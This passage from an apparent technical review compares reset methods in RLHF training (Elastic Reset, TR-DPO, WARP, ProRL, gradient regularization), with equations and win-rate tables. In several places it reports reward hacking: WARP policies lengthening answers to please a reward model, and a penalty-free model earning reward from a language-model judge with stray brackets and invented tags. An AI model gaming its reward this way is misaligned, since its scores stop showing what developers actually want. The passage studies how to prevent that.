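The appendix's finding on reset intervals may not apply across tasks, because it comes from one small model on one task, and the longest interval tested was only three and a half times the shortest. Intervals differ much more between tasks. The StackLLaMA interval of 260 epochs, for example, would never trigger a reset in the film-review experiment. The intervals in the three main experiments are closer as a share of the whole run, at 46, 34 and 43 per cent, but a developer can use that pattern only after deciding how long to train.

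## Is it better to reset the policy or the reference it is penalised against?

Elastic Reset moves the policy back towards the initial model. Most later methods reset the reference model instead, usually by replacing it with a recent copy of the policy. Researchers call both of these resets, but they have opposite effects. Resetting the policy removes some of its drift along with some of its reward. Resetting the reference keeps both and sets the KL penalty to zero, because the policy and its reference are now the same model, so the policy can move further before the penalty restrains it again.

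No published experiment appears to compare Elastic Reset directly with a reference reset. The evidence for each comes from different models and tasks, and only reference resets have done well under a gold reward model. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) uses "reset" to mean having the model start writing from partway through an answer in a dataset, and it doesn't reset any weights.

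### References that follow the policy

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) updates the reference during direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It still needs a reference because its loss falls as the policy favours the preferred answer more strongly than the reference does. The soft version of the paper's method, TR-DPO, mixes a share of the policy's weights into the reference at every step, and the hard version copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals.

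TR-DPO updates the reference model during training to address a problem with DPO, in which the preferred and rejected answers often both become less probable, so that answers outside the dataset become more probable. The hypothesis was that this is hard to reverse once the loss function has little curvature left, and that a new reference would restore the curvature. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, TR-DPO improved the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 9.5 points over DPO.

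WARP, a method from Google DeepMind, moves the reference and also pulls the policy back. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, applied it to the 7-billion-parameter model Gemma in rounds:

1. Train two policies from the same starting weights, penalising each for diverging from a moving average of its own weights.
2. Merge the two policies, using a form of interpolation that preserves the size of their changes.
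3. Move the merged weights back towards the round's starting weights: θnew = (1 − s)θstart + s·θmerged, usually with s = 0.3.
4. Start the next round from θnew.

Step 3 resembles Elastic Reset's policy reset, but s directly sets how much of the round's movement to keep. It worked because moving back reduced the KL divergence by a larger proportion than it reduced the reward. It pulls the policy towards the start of the current round, so the policy can still get further from the initial model with each round.

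Ramé and colleagues list Elastic Reset among the most similar earlier methods, describing it as an iterative approach that uses the average as a new starting point, but they didn't run it as a baseline. They count the averaged reference in the KL penalty among the features that distinguish their method, WARP, and note that two earlier methods, including TR-DPO, had used such a reference only for direct preference optimization.

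The averaged reference gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than a fixed one. With a fixed reference and a β of 0.1, the reward levelled off early. With a β of 0.01, it matched the averaged reference's reward at low divergence but then levelled off too. Ramé and colleagues also averaged the weights of policies trained against a fixed reference, and the averaged policies did at least as well as the original ones. This supports the 2023 finding that part of Elastic Reset's benefit comes from averaging alone.

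They had no gold reward model, because they used the largest reward model available for training. The policies showed signs of reward hacking. At the same KL divergence, those from the third round wrote longer answers than those from the first, probably because reward models often prefer long answers. The graph of reward against KL divergence improved from round to round while this problem got worse.

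### Limiting speed or distance

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses an averaged reference with GRPO to train reasoning models. Its one sentence on Elastic Reset notes that the method keeps an average but doesn't use it as the reference. The paper's training equations show how an averaged reference differs from a fixed one.

Suppose the reward pushes the weights steadily in one direction with gradient g. Let α be the learning rate, and let λ measure how strongly the policy's outputs respond to a change of weights in that direction. Against a fixed reference, the policy stops where the penalty balances the push, at a distance of g/(βλ) from the initial model. Against an average with decay η, the policy never stops. Its speed settles at

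αg · (1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

per step, compared with αg without a penalty. With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, the policy moves at half speed for as long as the push lasts. In practice g and λ change during training, so this is only a rough guide. Zhang and Ba also show that the gap between the policy and its average stays stable only if αβλ is below 1 + η for the most sensitive direction. Above that, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

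An averaged reference therefore limits how fast the policy moves but not how far. Elastic Reset can also limit the distance, but only if the initial model still makes up a noticeable share of the average at each reset.

With Zhang and Ba's method, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 53.9 per cent on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, against 50.8 per cent with ordinary GRPO. On HotpotQA, where a model answers questions using a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 29.7 to 45.8 per cent. These gains can't be credited to the averaged reference alone, because the method also estimates the KL divergence in a new way, calculating it exactly for the most probable next tokens (words or parts of words) and sampling from the rest.

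### Resets during long reasoning runs

NVIDIA researchers introduced hard reference resets for reasoning models in 2025, in a method called ProRL. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from the same company, explains why the resets were needed. As the policy moved away from a fixed reference, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the policy's updates shrank, even though β was only 0.0001. The researchers then copied a recent version of the policy into the reference and cleared the optimizer state, the running record of past gradients that the training algorithm uses to scale its steps.

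The researchers reset the reference whenever scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving. The final model scored an average of 14.7 points higher than the starting model in mathematics and 13.9 points higher in coding, but most resets coincided with other changes, including added training data, a penalty for answers that never ended and twice as many answers per prompt. The clearest evidence that resetting helped comes from the second run. After the first run became unstable, they reset the reference and continued with the same set-up, and scores rose again. But they also cleared the optimizer state, which may have been what helped.

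### Are resets just a weaker penalty?

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann, Noukhovitch and two colleagues, tests reference resets much more carefully. If the problem is that the penalty grows too large, a smaller β should solve it without resets. In theory, lowering β and resetting the reference should lead to the same policy.

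Suppose the policy reaches the ideal optimum in every round. After the first round, its answers have probabilities

π1(y|x) ∝ πθ0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The reset makes π1 the new reference, so the second round ends at

π2(y|x) ∝ π1(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ∝ πθ0(y|x) · exp(2r(x,y)/β)

Each further round multiplies in the same factor. After i rounds,

πi(y|x) ∝ πθ0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/(β/i))

which is the optimum for a single round against the initial model with a penalty of β/i. For example, if one answer scores a point more than another and β = 1, each round multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7. Three rounds multiply them by about 20, and so does one round with β = 1/3. With enough rounds, the ideal policy gives only the answers that the reward model scores highest, whatever the reward model's faults.

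Ackermann and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the pairs for training the proxy and later to judge the policies. Resets with β = 0.3 reached about the same proxy reward after 1,200 steps as training without resets at β = 0.06, as the theory predicts. But their gold reward was significantly higher, and no fixed β matched the resets.

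The researchers also tried a schedule that kept the initial model as the reference and lowered the penalty to β/i in round i. It did better than a fixed β but still not as well as resets. This is the more demanding test, because the schedule and the resets have the same ideal optimum in every round. In fact, if all earlier rounds reached their optimum, the penalised reward in round i would be

r − β log(π/πi−1) = i · [r − (β/i) log(π/πθ0)] + a constant for each prompt

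The expression in square brackets is the scheduled version. In the ideal case, the two would differ only by a factor of i, and Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, largely cancels that factor. The advantage of resets must therefore come mostly from something the ideal case leaves out. Real rounds end before the policy has learned everything the proxy favours, and the next round starts from that partly trained policy and stays near it.

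### The flat-optimum explanation

Ackermann and colleagues think staying near that policy helps because long training brings the policy to a flat optimum, where small changes to the weights barely reduce the reward. Their theory links flatness to the reward model's accuracy. If the reward barely changes when the weights change a little, it should also barely change between similar answers. If similar answers really are about equally good, a reward model that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one. A policy at a flat optimum rarely produces such pairs, so it avoids this kind of error.

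The second step gives a lower bound on the reward model's error. Let P be the probability that two of the policy's answers are within a distance δ of each other but have proxy rewards more than K apart. Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, with K larger than Lδ. Then the reward model's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 · [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² · P

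where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the function in the Bradley–Terry model. If K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the extra loss is at least 0.02. That is small next to the loss of 0.69 from pure guessing, so the bound shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

In a training run with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient became large after each reset while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. Longer rounds also gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence, but the researchers chose 200 steps per round because 400 required too much compute. ProRL, by contrast, resets when progress stalls, which may be too early if the flat-optimum account is right.

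These results fit the theory but don't show that flatness causes the improvement. The proof assumes that actions are continuous, like the movements of a robot arm, whereas a language model chooses from separate tokens. The proof also needs a measure of distance under which similar answers have similar true rewards. That is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

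A flat optimum can also be wrong. For example, if a reward model consistently overrates long answers, a policy that writes them may be at a broad, stable optimum. The growing length of WARP's answers could be an example, though Ramé and colleagues didn't measure flatness. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that seeking flat optima could cause reward hacking in such cases, but they didn't see it in their experiments.

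### Win rates with and without resets

On TL;DR, the gold reward model compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won.

| Policy | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
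| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets improved GRPO by 8 to 16 points for three of the four models and made no real difference for the fourth. The researchers give no error ranges, but three gains of this size are unlikely to be luck. TR-DPO did about as well as plain DPO, so this experiment didn't reproduce the gains that Gorbatovski and colleagues found. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets help DPO less because it has no separate reward model whose sharp peaks a policy could exploit.

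This is stronger evidence of better answers than anything in the 2023 paper, where a rise in proxy reward could have been reward hacking. But the researchers didn't check whether their policies kept unrelated abilities such as programming, and the best evidence for Elastic Reset concerns those abilities. They described Elastic Reset in their review of earlier work but didn't run it, even though the Elastic Reset paper's lead author is one of them.

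Resets did less well on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results. Here the researchers also tested explicit gradient regularization, which seeks flat optima directly. It subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared size from the objective, and estimates the effect by computing the gradient at the current weights and at slightly shifted ones. It needs no KL penalty or reference model. The table again shows win rates in per cent.

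| Qwen 2.5 policy | No regularization | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

With the largest model, resets did worse than an ordinary penalty. One possible reason is that the run lasted at most 500 steps, which allowed only two resets at the usual interval of 200 steps.

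The researchers repeated the whole process, including reward model training, three times for the 1.5B model. The KL penalty's win rate ranged from 25.1 to 38.5 per cent, a much wider spread than the gaps between methods. Reference resets lost to the penalty in two of the three repeats. In the third, which had the most accurate reward model, they beat the penalty by 42.4 to 38.5 per cent and also beat gradient regularization. These results therefore don't suggest that reference resets are especially good at coping with a poor reward model.

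The success of gradient regularization supports the idea that flat optima are useful, but it doesn't show that resets work for the same reason. Resets mostly didn't work on this task.

### Elastic Reset with GRPO, and without a penalty

GRPO, now common for training reasoning models, has no value function to keep after a reset. If Elastic Reset's gains depend on a better-trained value function, they would disappear with GRPO. But GRPO would also avoid the inflated predictions a value function makes just after a reset, because it compares the current policy's answers with one another.

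The averaging and the pull towards the initial model don't depend on a value function, so both could carry over to methods without one. Elastic Reset worked without a value function in the Translation Game, which offers some support, though the game's second network may have helped. After a policy reset, the optimizer state is still based on gradients at weights the policy no longer has, so developers would also have to decide whether to clear it, as ProRL does.

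According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty altogether, while those of Kimi K2 kept it for stability. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may differ. *Scaling Up RL* suggests that the choice depends on the starting model. It found that dropping the penalty tends to suit models with no supervised fine-tuning, whereas its own starting model could already reason well and benefited from a small penalty.

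Whether a penalty helps also depends on the type of reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When a program checked the answers, the 0.5B model solved 52.1 per cent of the problems without a penalty and 44.2 per cent with one. When a small language model judged the answers instead, a 1.5B model trained without a penalty learned to earn reward with stray brackets and invented tags, and its accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. With a penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5 per cent, and with gradient regularization to 67.8 per cent.

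Resetting the reference doesn't help developers who have dropped the penalty, because they have no reference to reset. They could still use Elastic Reset, since it changes the policy's weights directly. In the 2023 film-review tests, Elastic Reset without a penalty roughly matched PPO's best penalised result.
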